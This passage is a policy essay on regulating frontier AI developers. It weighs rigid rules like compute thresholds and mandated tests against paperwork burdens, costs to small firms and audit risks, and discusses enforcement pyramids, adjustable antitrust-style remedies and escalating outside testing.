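A rigid rule can go out of date quickly. SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If researchers found a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth as much computation, neither would cover it until lawmakers changed the number. A required test can also become outdated, and developers would have to keep running it even if every new model passed it.

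Strict rules also produce paperwork. A safety engineer who spends two days a week documenting tests has only three days to run them. Braithwaite's later work on nursing homes uses "ritualism" to mean following procedures carefully while losing sight of their purpose. An AI company could fall into ritualism without any bad faith, because inspectors can count documents more easily than dangers.

Fixed costs fall hardest on smaller companies. A $20 million annual compliance cost would be 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but 0.05% for one that takes in $40 billion. Large developers may therefore be comfortable with strict rules. Exempting smaller companies, as most of SB 53 does, solves this problem, but the rules then don't cover a smaller company that trains a dangerous model.

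Inspection carries its own risks. NetChoice, an industry group, warned that the "aggressive auditing regime" in a bipartisan AI bill could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The group is defending its industry's interests, but the warning has some merit because each audit gives more people access to secrets that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal.

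The loss of goodwill is harder to measure. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that companies become resentful and less willing to share information when inspectors enforce every rule to the letter. Anthropic gave METR more access than any law required. If the first result were a fine for a missing form, Anthropic's lawyers might advise against giving that access again.

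### Tightening rules when a company evades them

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a pyramid of enforcement. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and, only when a company gives cause, moves up through warnings and penalties to revoking its licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Few companies should ever lose their licence, but all of them have to believe that the regulator would revoke it. SB 53's penalties stop at $1 million per violation, while the EU can order a recall.

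Antitrust remedies rarely work like this. Bougette and Marty explain that in the EU a company can ask the authority to relax an obligation when circumstances change, but the authority cannot tighten one when the company finds a gap in it. They propose letting the authority tighten obligations under conditions written into the original decision. The US Justice Department sought a similar provision, an order that would make Google sell Android if behavioural remedies proved insufficient, but the judge refused.

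Bougette and Marty also want limits on this flexibility. They accept tightening a remedy when the market changes unexpectedly or the company behaves opportunistically. They are warier of letting an authority correct its own poor choices, because it could then revise a remedy whenever it liked and end up steering the market. Companies could not predict their obligations, and the authority might replace a remedy while a court was still reviewing the first version.

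The fear of turning antitrust into regulation matters little in AI safety, because a legislature can openly create a regulator. Predictability still matters, since a developer may plan its safeguards a year before a release. But a ban on correcting mistakes in the rules would be harmful when nobody yet knows how to write a good test. Revising the rules every year, with public reasons and several months' notice, would probably be better than waiting for a developer to misbehave before changing them.

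Escalating step by step up an enforcement pyramid also may not be feasible when the risk is catastrophic, as Robert Baldwin and Julia Black point out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). If a model were already helping someone make a biological weapon, a regulator could not start with a warning. It would need an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, and could use the pyramid for less urgent failures.

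A law could set out in advance what happens when an outside team finds a dangerous capability that a developer missed. The team would test the developer's next three major models before release. If it found nothing more, the developer would go back to testing its models itself. If it found another missed capability, the developer would need official approval for every release for two years. At OpenAI's recent release pace, a careful developer would be free of the extra tests in less than a year. The regulator would have to decide which models counted as major, or a developer could use up its three tests on trivial ones.
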